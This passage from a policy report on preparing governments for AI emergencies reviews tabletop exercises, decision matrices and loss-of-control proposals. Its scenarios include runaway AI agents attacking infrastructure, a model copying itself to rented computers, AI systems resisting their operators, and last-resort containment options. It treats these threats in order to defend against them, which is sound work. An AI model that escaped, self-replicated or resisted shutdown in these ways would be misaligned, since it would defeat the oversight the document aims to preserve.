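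A simple calculation shows how much it can be worth to identify the culprit before responding. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that China is responsible, a 30% chance that a runaway AI is and a 20% chance that terrorists are. The right response would prevent $100 billion of damage and a wrong one would prevent none. If officials act at once on their best guess, they prevent $50 billion on average. If investigators can identify the culprit for certain in three days and the delay costs $20 billion, waiting prevents a net $80 billion. Waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than $50 billion. This probably understates the value of knowing, because a mistaken response against China could start a war.

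Players in every run therefore wanted the government to be able to analyse and trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They expected to need help from AI companies, which employ most of the people with the right skills. They also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised. Smith and colleagues call these no-regret responses. The label suits stronger defences, which do little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary, but it suits isolating data centres less well because hospitals and banks may depend on them.

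All four groups wanted to shut down the dangerous machines, but none knew how to do so selectively. They lacked a list of vulnerable systems and a way to coordinate with the companies that made and ran them. In the second turn, they wanted to attack the AI agents. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone network, so the government might not be able to issue its orders.

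Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to destroy robots that might be dangerous, but others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. It is useful to discover a disagreement like this in advance, because a government that hasn't settled it could give contradictory instructions in the first hours of a crisis.

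### Exercises on AGI, pandemics, jobs and cybercrime

RAND's first published report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes six runs of an exercise about a crisis in which nobody has yet been hurt. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, an American company declares that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

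The players could not tell whether either claim was technically credible. Their advice also depended on which danger worried them more. Those most afraid of falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Both groups had received the same briefing, so their recommendations reflected the choice of players as much as the crisis.

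In the viral uplift scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. Players disagreed about whether AI had changed the biological threat fundamentally or only made it somewhat worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural epidemic.

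The largest set of games concerns the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) brings together 26 games played from April 2025 to May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could quickly displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm safety nets. Their agreement is weak evidence that this will happen, because the designers had already written job losses into the scenarios. The games are better evidence that people from these fields doubt the government could cope with such losses.

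RAND worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a failure and damaging a national asset.

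In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download. Any influence the government had over the first developer is now of little use. A planner could use the same event to test any plan that relies on one company's cooperation, such as the plan for the emergency team.

The European officials lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and wanted governments to agree on escalation thresholds beforehand. They had no independent way to evaluate the model, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They found that practical advice for the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence.

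### A longer game about the race to build AI

In a "Day After" exercise the crisis has already happened, so players can't learn how their own earlier decisions might have caused it. Intelligence Rising, a strategy game that researchers ran from September 2020 to July 2024, covers the years before a crisis. Over several hours, players lead governments and AI companies, and each turn they decide what to research, which policies to adopt and whether to cooperate. Facilitators then work out the consequences and update the game world. A government that starts a race in one turn may face an unsafe system a few turns later.

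Over 43 games, the facilitators often saw races between companies or countries make the simulated world more dangerous. Players reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, because a lead in AI gives little advantage if a rival can steal the model.

These lessons depend heavily on the facilitators, who chose which technologies were possible and decided what happened when players acted. An independent party later questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had learned, which provides some check on their memories, but these same people had designed or run the games. RAND's dedicated note-takers provide a better record of each session, but its players never find out whether their advice would have worked.

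### Findings that recur

The table shows what players wanted in the five sets of RAND exercises.

| Exercise | Runs | Crisis | What players wanted or feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | A race to AGI | A way to check technical claims |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack by runaway AI | Fast attribution and selective shutdown |
| Viral uplift | 10 | A pandemic from an AI-designed virus | Biological surveillance and early warning |
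| Economic and societal impacts | 26 | Economic disruption by AI | Workers displaced faster than safety nets could handle |
| Germany, Netherlands and France | 3 | Criminal misuse of a national AI model | Agreed thresholds and independent evaluation |

The most consistent finding is that governments do not know enough about AI systems to judge them during a crisis. In Two Moonshots the players could not assess a company's claim to have built AGI, in the Robot Insurgency they could not identify the attacker, and in Europe they had to trust the developer. All three problems would be easier to handle if governments had technical staff who could examine a model without relying on its developer.

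Communication was another common problem. Players in both the Robot Insurgency and the European exercises wanted working arrangements with AI companies and foreign governments in place before a crisis, because negotiating during one took too long. The American players wanted a back channel to China to discuss runaway AI. Intelligence Rising, a different kind of game, also supports the emphasis on international cooperation.

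A finding that appears in several exercises deserves more weight than one that appears once, but these exercises were not independent. The same organisation designed the RAND games, some of the same people analysed several of them, and each game put players in the position of a government dealing with AI. Shared design choices can produce the same finding repeatedly. For example, if a designer leaves the AI company's executives out of the game, players will naturally complain that they lack information from the company.

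### Choices for the organiser

The minister's staff now have to decide whether to invite only the officials who would respond to a real escape to the emergency team's exercise, or a mixture of officials, engineers and outsiders. Officials know which powers they have and would remember the experience in a real crisis. Outsiders are more likely to question habits that everyone in the ministry takes for granted. RAND wanted a wide range of players because nobody knows which expertise an AI crisis will require. However, about two thirds of the Robot Insurgency players were analysts, and only the fourth run consisted entirely of current and former officials, so the four runs are more useful for finding good ideas than for predicting how a real committee would behave.

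The staff must also choose between repeating one scenario and trying several. If several groups play the same scenario, differences in their decisions come mostly from the players. Running one group through several scenarios can show which of its problems recur. An organiser with time for only four sessions might run two contrasting scenarios twice each, such as a model escaping from a single company and a downloadable model that nobody can withdraw.

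With a fixed script, the second turn is the same whatever the players decided in the first. This makes runs easy to compare and guarantees that every group reaches the question the organiser cares about. But if the emergency team orders a shutdown within an hour and the model spreads anyway because the script requires it, the players may conclude that speed doesn't matter. In free play, the outcome depends on how good the players' decisions are, but the exercise needs a referee whom everyone trusts, and two runs may have little in common by the end. The organisers of Millennium Challenge caused lasting resentment by promising something close to free play and then restricting the enemy when it won.

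A compromise is to prepare two versions of the second turn. The players face ten surviving copies of the model if they contact the computer rental firms within the first 30 minutes, and 1,000 if they don't. The organiser has to set that condition before the exercise begins, so that nobody can adjust it to protect the plan.

The staff also need to decide who will read the results. Players speak more freely if their names and mistakes stay private, and publishing a detailed list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But secrecy makes it easy to bury embarrassing findings and prevents other governments from learning from them. RAND publishes what its players said without naming them. The ministry could do the same and keep a separate confidential list of technical weaknesses, each with an official responsible for fixing it. Someone has to check later that the fixes were made, because exercises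 before both Hurricane Katrina and Covid-19 exposed problems that governments left unsolved.

An exercise can be run poorly even when its format is well chosen. Shugarman, Eiseman and colleagues (2005), in *Enhancing Public Health Preparedness*, had experts score 37 exercises for public health emergencies, and the scores varied substantially. An organiser can avoid one common weakness by writing down beforehand what the exercise is meant to test. "Improve coordination" is too vague an aim, whereas "find out whether the team can reach a person with authority at the company, the rental firm and the foreign ministry within an hour" gives the note-takers something to observe.

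### What a few runs can establish

An exercise is good at showing that a problem exists. If one group can't find anyone with the authority to sign a shutdown order, the ministry has a problem and doesn't need to repeat the exercise with 20 more groups to confirm it. Exercises are much worse at showing how often something would happen.

Suppose a problem has a probability *q* of coming up in any one run. The chance that it comes up at least once in *n* independent runs is

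1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 30%, one run has a 30% chance of revealing the problem, four runs have a 76% chance and ten runs have a 97% chance. Ten runs have only a 65% chance of revealing a problem that comes up in 10% of runs. A ministry that holds one exercise and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned very little.

Four groups making the same recommendation is weak evidence of what other groups would do. If each group had only a 50% chance of recommending cooperation with China, all four would still recommend it one time in 16. To estimate the share of groups that would make a particular choice to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, an organiser could need about 96 runs, or more than 1,200 people at 13 players per run. The players would also have to be a random sample of the officials who might face the crisis. RAND's players were not, because it invited people partly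 for their interest in AI and partly on one another's recommendation. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency between runs.

Running an exercise more times cannot correct a mistake in its scenario. In the Robot Insurgency, players learned for certain after a week that AI agents were responsible, because the designers told them. In a real crisis, investigators might disagree for months. Players also had no reason to consider a danger that the designers had left out. If British officials had run a thousand influenza exercises in 2015, they might have produced excellent plans for distributing antiviral drugs but no system for tracing contacts.

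One remedy is to compare the results with evidence from other methods. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combined five tabletop exercises with interviews and a review of earlier research to study what businesses and civil society could do about the risks of AI. If practitioners who never saw the scenario report the same problem as the players, the problem is less likely to be an artifact of the scenario.

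Smith and colleagues plan to use later runs as a kind of experiment. They could give players a capability that earlier groups lacked, such as fast attribution, and see whether it helps. The minister's staff could do this on a small scale by running the same crisis with and without the emergency team. If both groups do equally well, the team may be unnecessary, at least for that crisis. If one group does better, though, it may just have had better players, since there are so few runs.

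### Role-play as a way to predict decisions

RAND uses its exercises to prepare for decisions, and Girven says the aim is not prediction. There is some evidence, though, that role-play can predict what people in a conflict will do. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested this in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) with six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, which he disguised so that people would not recognise them. Some participants predicted the outcomes using their own judgement, as did experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Other participants acted out the conflicts as the opposing sides, and Green treated the decisions they reached as predictions.

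| Method | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 158 | 64% |

Random guessing would have been right a little more than a quarter of the time. The role-players were mostly students with no special knowledge of the disputes. They probably did better because each side had to react to what the other side actually said, whereas one person struggles to imagine several rounds of offers and refusals from both points of view. Expertise did not make up for this difficulty in a later study of eight conflicts by Green and Scott Armstrong, in which experts who relied on unaided judgement were right 32% of the time and novices 29%.

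These results are impressive, but they come from a small number of conflicts, and participants chose from a short list of possible outcomes. Role-play was also wrong more than a third of the time, and it took 933 people to produce 158 forecasts.

More importantly, Green's players faced people who represented the other side and had different goals, whereas all the players in RAND's "Day After" exercises advise the same president, and the designers write the opponent's moves in advance. His accuracy rates are therefore weak evidence of whether a real president's advisers would do what RAND's players did. Green's method may not work at all for a runaway AI, because nobody knows whether a person playing the AI would behave anything like it.

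But the emergency team's plan also depends on how people act. One group could play the ministry, another the executives and lawyers of the company whose model has escaped, and a third the government of the country where the copies are running. If the company group waits two days to report the escape in four out of five sessions, the staff should take seriously that a real company might do the same. They could then change the penalties for late reporting and repeat the sessions.

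### War games played by language models

Language models can make up for the shortage of players. One model can play a minister, a general and a foreign leader at the same time, and it can repeat the game thousands of times overnight. The computer scientists Mark Riedl and Glenn Matlin argue against relying on such games without a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For these games, the evidence would have to show, at a minimum, that the model's decisions resemble those of the people it represents and that small changes in wording do not reverse the outcome.

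Early experiments support their caution. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of fictional countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with more than 200 national security experts. The models and the experts made similar choices overall but differed on particular actions. The models also played much the same way whether they were told to simulate pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

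Both studies used models that are now far out of date, and current ones may imitate people much better. Someone would still have to repeat the comparison for each new model, in the kind of crisis the planner cares about. Running the model thousands of times is no substitute. If officials would escalate a crisis 30% of the time and the model does so 60% of the time, more runs would only give a more precise estimate of the model's 60%.

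If a ministry used a model with concealed goals to rehearse losing control of AI, it would be taking advice from the kind of system it was trying to contain. For now, the exercise's designer can sensibly run a draft scenario through a model before the officials arrive, to find contradictions in the briefing papers or moves the designer has not prepared for. A mistake at that stage would do little harm, because people will still play the game.

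### AI companies' rehearsals and scenarios used as evidence

AI companies have started to rehearse crises too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI told Curi that it holds preparedness exercises but does not treat their scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

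According to Curi, the planning focuses on educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. The executives have a commercial interest in those laws. A company also needs to rehearse its emergency response, since it may be the only organisation able to trace its own model or withdraw it. A government would learn more from joining that rehearsal than from a briefing on legislation. It could find out how long the company takes to notice that its model has escaped, who decides whether to report it, and what the company would refuse to hand over.

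In *The Day After 2*, the communication scholar Sean Lawson (2026) sees these rehearsals as the latest version of a story Americans have heard about cyberattacks for 30 years. In that story, a catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and federal officials will act only afterwards unless the scenario frightens them into acting sooner. He objects that news media then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat. People take the danger seriously because important people are rehearsing for it, although the rehearsal adds no information about how likely it is.

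Lawson's best example is a 1996 RAND "Day After" study in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. The mismatch shows that a vivid scenario from a respected institution can be a poor guide to what an enemy will do. It does not discredit the exercise, which was never meant as a forecast, and defences may have improved partly because people took such exercises seriously.

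Lawson accepts that planning is valuable and that some researchers are making war games more systematic. His criticism is strongest against scenarios that a company uses to persuade politicians, and weaker against RAND's AI exercises, because RAND publishes their design, describes AGI as hypothetical and does not use the players' reactions to estimate the probability of a crisis. But RAND also has sponsors with views on the subject. Donors to the centre that ran the Robot Insurgency include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded work on AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings.

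Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data on tens of thousands of customers of South Korean financial organisations, and AI models have broken into outside systems during tests. None of these incidents cut off a city's water or electricity, but they make a serious AI-enabled cyberattack more plausible. An official should judge the danger from such incidents and from tests of what models can do, rather than from a scenario.

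As with written scenarios, the organiser can ask players how likely the crisis is before the briefing and again at the end. If the average rises from 5% to 20%, and the briefing included no real evidence that was new to them, the ministry should use the first estimates to decide how much to spend, and use the exercise only for its list of things that went wrong.

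## Choosing what to prepare now

After a premortem, a red team and a tabletop exercise, the minister's staff will have more ideas than they can pay for. To compare the ideas, they can go back to the scenarios and ask the same questions about each scenario. Who would notice the crisis, and who would be in charge of it? What powers and tools would that person need, and could anyone get them in time?

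### From a scenario to a list of measures

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked through three scenarios for the American government. In one, a company uses a new model to automate its own AI research, and progress becomes too fast to control. Some employees think the model threatens national security but don't know whom to tell. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a government hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. They also recommend regular interviews with employees of AI companies, and auditors who work inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

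The table gives invented answers to the same questions about the minister's scenario, in which a company's unreleased model copies itself to rented computers.

| Question | Answer today | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Who would notice? | The rental firm might see an odd customer, but it has no reason to tell anyone. | Require rental firms to report certain patterns of use. |
| Who would be in charge? | The interior ministry and the cybersecurity agency each expect the other to lead. | Name one of them now. |
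| What powers would they need? | They can give orders to the AI company but not to the rental firm. | Extend the power to rental firms. |
| Could they get it in time? | A new law takes a year, and the copies could spread in days. | Pass the law before a crisis. |

Planners can remove many ideas from the list by asking how long each would take to carry out. A government can organise a press conference in an afternoon, so it doesn't need to prepare one years ahead, but it can't pass a law or train a forensic team that quickly.

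Mengesha and colleagues list 65 response capabilities, each described as an action plus a target, such as cutting off computing power or restoring infrastructure. An idea like "better coordination" has to become more specific before it can go on the list. Sixty-five is far more than any government could afford to develop at once.

Some measures may also be impractical. In early 2025, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 American experts to assess 11 categories of measures against AI catastrophes, and the experts were not very optimistic that the measures were feasible (*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 2026). Before rating a measure, the staff should therefore ask whoever would have to carry it out whether it is possible.

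### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is RAND's method for starting from a proposed decision instead of a prediction, as Lempert recommends. A robust plan performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any one of them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps. First, the people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Second, analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of futures. Third, they look for conditions that the failures have in common. Fourth, everyone considers whether a repair is worth its cost, and the analysts test the repaired plan in the same way.

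One example is a water agency in Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures and counted it as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 futures.

RAND varied six uncertain factors, and the plan became too expensive when three of them were unfavorable at the same time: rain and snow decreased by at least 10%, at least 3% less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. The agency could cope with any one of these changes alone.

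The cheapest fix was to keep the plan but check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and act if the gap grew too large. This alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency also decided to expand recycling and store more water from wet years, which reduced the failures to 25. A longer list of improvements would have removed nearly all the failures, but the agency judged them too difficult to carry out.

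The method can also show which assumption the answer depends on. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the guarantee saved money if Congress would otherwise pay almost any compensation. People could then debate how a future Congress would behave, which they understood better than the probability of an attack.

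These are RAND's accounts of its own successes. The analysts chose which futures to include, so failure in 120 of 200 futures doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

The method is harder to apply to AI because nobody can model a runaway AI as well as a hydrologist can model an aquifer. But planners can follow the same steps by hand with a few scenarios. The minister's staff did this when they found that an order to one company achieved little in any scenario where many people had copies of the AI.

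### Rating each measure in each scenario

Mengesha and colleagues replace the computer model with human judgement. They draw up a matrix with a row for each response capability and a column for each scenario, and rate every combination. They start with three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government put it in place during the crisis, without having prepared?
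- Necessary: would the response fail without it?

They then score the capability from 1 to 3 on both effectiveness and side effects. For effectiveness, 1 means that it makes no noticeable difference and 3 means that it changes the course of the crisis. For side effects, 1 means that using it takes only money and effort. A 3 means severe harm, either because the harm lasts for years after the government stops using the capability or because it falls on people who were in little danger.

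Two raters can give the same capability different scores because they imagined different moments in the crisis. The raters therefore judge each capability at the earliest point when a well-meaning government would know it needed the capability and could use it. They also assume that any earlier capability it depends on is missing and that later ones are in place. For example, they would rate a shutdown as if nobody had built an early warning system but a team was ready to clean the infected machines afterwards. They write down their reasons before choosing a score.

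A decision rule turns the ratings into a ranking. For each capability, the planner counts the scenarios in which it meets the rule's conditions.

| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of 2 or less |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, side effects of 2 or less |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of 1 |
| No-substitute | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 |
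| Worst-case | Same as no-substitute, but counting only scenarios that threaten human survival |

Mengesha and colleagues prefer these rules to a single total score, because a high score for effectiveness could hide a terrible side effect in the total.

### A small matrix worked through

Suppose the minister is considering three measures. The joint incident team is a version of her emergency team that must coordinate the response to any AI crisis but cannot switch anything off. The emergency shutdown is a legal and technical means of cutting off rented computing. The public warning service tells people what has happened and what to do. All three are applicable in every scenario. Each cell shows, in order, whether the measure is necessary, how effective it is, and what side effects it has.

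| Scenario | Joint incident team | Emergency shutdown | Public warning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes to one rental firm | no, 2, 1 | yes, 3, 2 | no, 2, 1 |
| Copies spread through many rental firms | no, 2, 1 | yes, 3, 3 | no, 1, 1 |
| Terrorists release a virus designed with AI | no, 2, 1 | no, 1, 3 | yes, 2, 2 |
| Criminals use AI to raid bank accounts | no, 2, 1 | no, 1, 3 | no, 2, 1 |

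The shutdown would have worse side effects in the second scenario than in the first because hospitals and banks use many of the same rental firms. In the last two scenarios, it would cause that damage with almost no benefit, since the virus is already spreading and the criminals have their own computers.

The next table shows the number of scenarios, out of four, in which each measure meets each rule.

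| Rule | Joint incident team | Emergency shutdown | Public warning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| No-substitute | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Decisive-only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Do-no-harm | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The no-regret rule ranks the team first because it helps a little in every scenario, and the shutdown last because it is useful in only two. The no-substitute rule reverses the order because other officials could do the team's work, though less well, while the response to those two scenarios fails without the shutdown. If the minister followed only the no-regret rule, the government would be well coordinated but unable to stop an escaped model.

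The side-effect scores describe what happens when a government uses a measure, but the minister is deciding whether to prepare it. She can have the shutdown order drafted and tested with one rental firm without cutting off any hospitals. Preparing the shutdown is therefore much less risky than its scores of 2 and 3 suggest, as long as nobody can use the order carelessly or for political ends.

The ranking also depends on a few doubtful judgements. If a second rater believed that no other officials could do the joint team's work, the team's no-substitute score would rise from 0 to 4. The choice of scenarios matters too, because replacing the bank raids with another escape to a single rental firm would raise the shutdown's no-substitute score from 2 to 3.

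Adding probabilities can change the order again. Suppose one of the four crises will happen, and their chances, from the top row to the bottom, are 10%, 5%, 25% and 60%. The minister then has a 15% chance of facing a crisis in which the shutdown has no substitute, and a 25% chance of facing one in which the warning service has none, so the warning service now ranks above the shutdown. Mengesha and colleagues leave out such weights because they would bring back the predictions that the method is meant to avoid. A planner who has even a rough range for each probability should still try the calculation both with and without them.

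### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have tested the method only on a small scale. They rated 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. A full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would have 1,820 cells, with up to five judgements in each. They also tried having language models do the rating, but say that someone must first check such ratings against expert judgement.

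Most of the rules produced a similar order, with mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top almost every time. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before settling how much risk it is willing to accept. Some agreement is to be expected, because four of the five rules require an effectiveness of at least 2 and so tend to favour the same capabilities. The decisive-only rule, which has a stricter condition, produced a different order. Mobilising institutions met that condition in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems already in use met it in 32%.

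The pilot also suggests that governments could improvise very little. The raters judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities would generally need preparation. They put the gap between what a government would need and what it could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can do some of the work.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities were essential. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 worked would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. Perfecting one would raise that chance only to 31%, while raising all 12 to 99% would bring it to about 89%. A government preparing for such a crisis would therefore do better to look for its weakest capability than to keep improving its best one.

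Mengesha and colleagues say they consider these results tentative. No government has fought a runaway AI, so the scores for effectiveness are informed guesses. The matrix shows what a government would need, but not what a particular government already has or how much to spend on each item. Their most practical advice costs little and doesn't depend on the exact scores. They want governments to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and to check now whether they have working contacts with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators.

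### Proposals for loss-of-control incidents

Several researchers have proposed measures for loss of control, but they disagree about where to begin. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, would begin before anything goes wrong, by limiting where people use an AI system, what it can access and what it has permission to do. For example, a system that schedules repairs at a power station might be able to read the sensors but not operate the switches. These limits work even if nobody understands the system's goals, but they become harder to maintain as companies find it profitable to give AI more freedom.

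*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) focuses on detecting incidents and passing on warnings. It recommends that AI companies write and rehearse escalation procedures and prepare fast containment measures, and that governments track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider requiring companies to report incidents. Wasil and colleagues would rely less on the companies because auditors would already be working inside them. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic overlooked a break-in for about seven months, which supports having outsiders check, although an auditor might have missed it too.

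*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers how to respond once an AI system has escaped control. It recommends different responses to accidents and to deliberate resistance. In an accident, several systems might interact too fast for people to follow. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers for this, like the rules that halt a stock market when prices fall too quickly. They disconnect the systems, and service resumes after people have investigated. If an AI system is working against its operators, he wants officials to authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. Otherwise, hidden copies of the system could restart as soon as the network came back.

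Officials may not know which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher concedes that his framework doesn't explain how to tell. If officials mistake a resisting system for an accident, they might reconnect it within the hour. A sensible compromise is to make the first, local disconnection automatic in both cases and require a person's approval before anyone reconnects the system. Automatically shutting down a whole country's networks would be far more dangerous, because a false alarm could itself cause a disaster.

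Gruetzemacher also suggests that officials should take a drastic step only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the step would cause. That leaves out the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a national shutdown of rented computing would cost $20 billion and prevent $100 billion of damage if the escape is real. To break even, officials would need at least a 20% chance that it is real. If hospitals and banks had backups that reduced the cost of the shutdown to $5 billion, the threshold would fall to 5%. Backups would therefore let officials act earlier, on weaker evidence, which is one of his main reasons for recommending them.

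People disagree most about last resorts. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world. The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to create electromagnetic pulses. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, many computers inside buildings would survive, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. The second, shutting down the internet, would be extremely difficult and would disrupt essential services. The third, releasing another AI to hunt the rogue one, is still speculative, and people could lose control of that AI too.

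Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, so prevention and planning before a crisis matter most. Gruetzemacher is somewhat more hopeful. He argues that a partial network shutdown could still slow an AI down, and that hunting programs might help remove copies of the AI after other measures had contained it. Neither has evidence from a real case. A minister choosing what to buy should give more weight to Vermeer's doubts, because an unreliable last resort could also tempt officials to take less care over prevention.

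### General resilience and tools for the worst cases

A government could decide that it will never guess the right scenario and spend its money on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of trouble. Brian Jackson of RAND makes this case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He thinks public debate focuses too much on extinction and limitless abundance, when many possible futures lie in between. In those futures, AI brings large benefits, but frequent accidents offset some of them. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems however good their safety devices are.

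Jackson adds an economic argument for resilience. Suppose one country gains $500 billion a year from AI and loses $200 billion to accidents, while a slower country gains $400 billion and loses $50 billion. The slower country is $50 billion a year better off. Its government could therefore support resilience even if it cared only about competition and thought catastrophe very unlikely.

People who disagree about AI can often agree on resilience. *AI as Normal Technology* favours it, and so do several researchers who take AGI seriously. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should put avoiding a strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an online essay, points out that defences able to stop a hostile superintelligence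 would also stop an obedient one used by a criminal or a rogue state. Its author doubts that such defences would be easy to build.

Resilience also has fewer political side effects than control. Installing backup generators doesn't concentrate power, but restricting access to AI can, as Barak warned in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen*. Giving a minister the power to switch off computing could have the same effect. Barak mentions greater openness about how governments and AI companies use AI as one response to that danger, so a minister who wants this power should require the government to publish every use of it.

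But general measures may not be enough in the worst cases. Jackson's argument is strongest for accidents that a country can absorb and learn from. Spare generators and well-trained hospital staff would help people survive an attack by a runaway AI, but they would not stop it from copying itself. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, four capabilities came up only in scenarios that threatened human survival, and all four were kinds of containment: cutting off computing power, models, deployed AI systems and infrastructure. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that governments have repeatedly seen a trend coming but failed to plan for its most difficult form, as with Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

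Departments can also use the word "resilience" to justify purchases they already wanted to make. Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable, but also reports that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. The minister should expect a department proposing a resilience measure to state, as for any other measure, in which scenarios it would help and by how much.

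General measures should probably come first, because they are useful in the most common crises and don't require planners to predict which one will happen. Planners can then use the gates in the matrix to choose a few specialised tools to add. A tool is worth adding if the response to a severe scenario would fail without it, if it would probably work, and if nobody could build it during the crisis. The emergency shutdown meets all three conditions if drafting the law and connecting the rental firms would take months. Electromagnetic pulses fail the second condition, because nobody can show that they would work.

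## Deciding in advance what will trigger action

Some of the measures on the minister's list are too expensive or restrictive to adopt against a danger that may be ten years away. Suppose that checking the identity of everyone who rents large amounts of computing power would cost the economy $2 billion a year. Each year she can safely wait saves that money and gives her time to learn whether the checks would work. But if she hasn't decided what she is waiting for, she will face the same argument about whether to act after every worrying test result. For this reason, the European officials in RAND's exercises wanted governments to settle their thresholds before a crisis.

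### What a usable trigger contains

A trigger needs an observable event, a threshold, someone to measure it, someone who must act, an action and a deadline. "The government will respond if AI becomes dangerous" includes only a vague actor. The table gives an invented example of a trigger for the identity checks.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Observable | A model copies itself out of a test network and keeps the copy running, without human help |
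| Threshold | At least one success in 60 attempts |
| Who measures | The national AI security institute, on a network that a second team has confirmed is sealed |
| Who must act | The interior minister or a named deputy |
| Action | Require computer rental firms to check the identity of large customers for 90 days |
| Deadline | 14 days after the result; if nobody decides, the checks start anyway |

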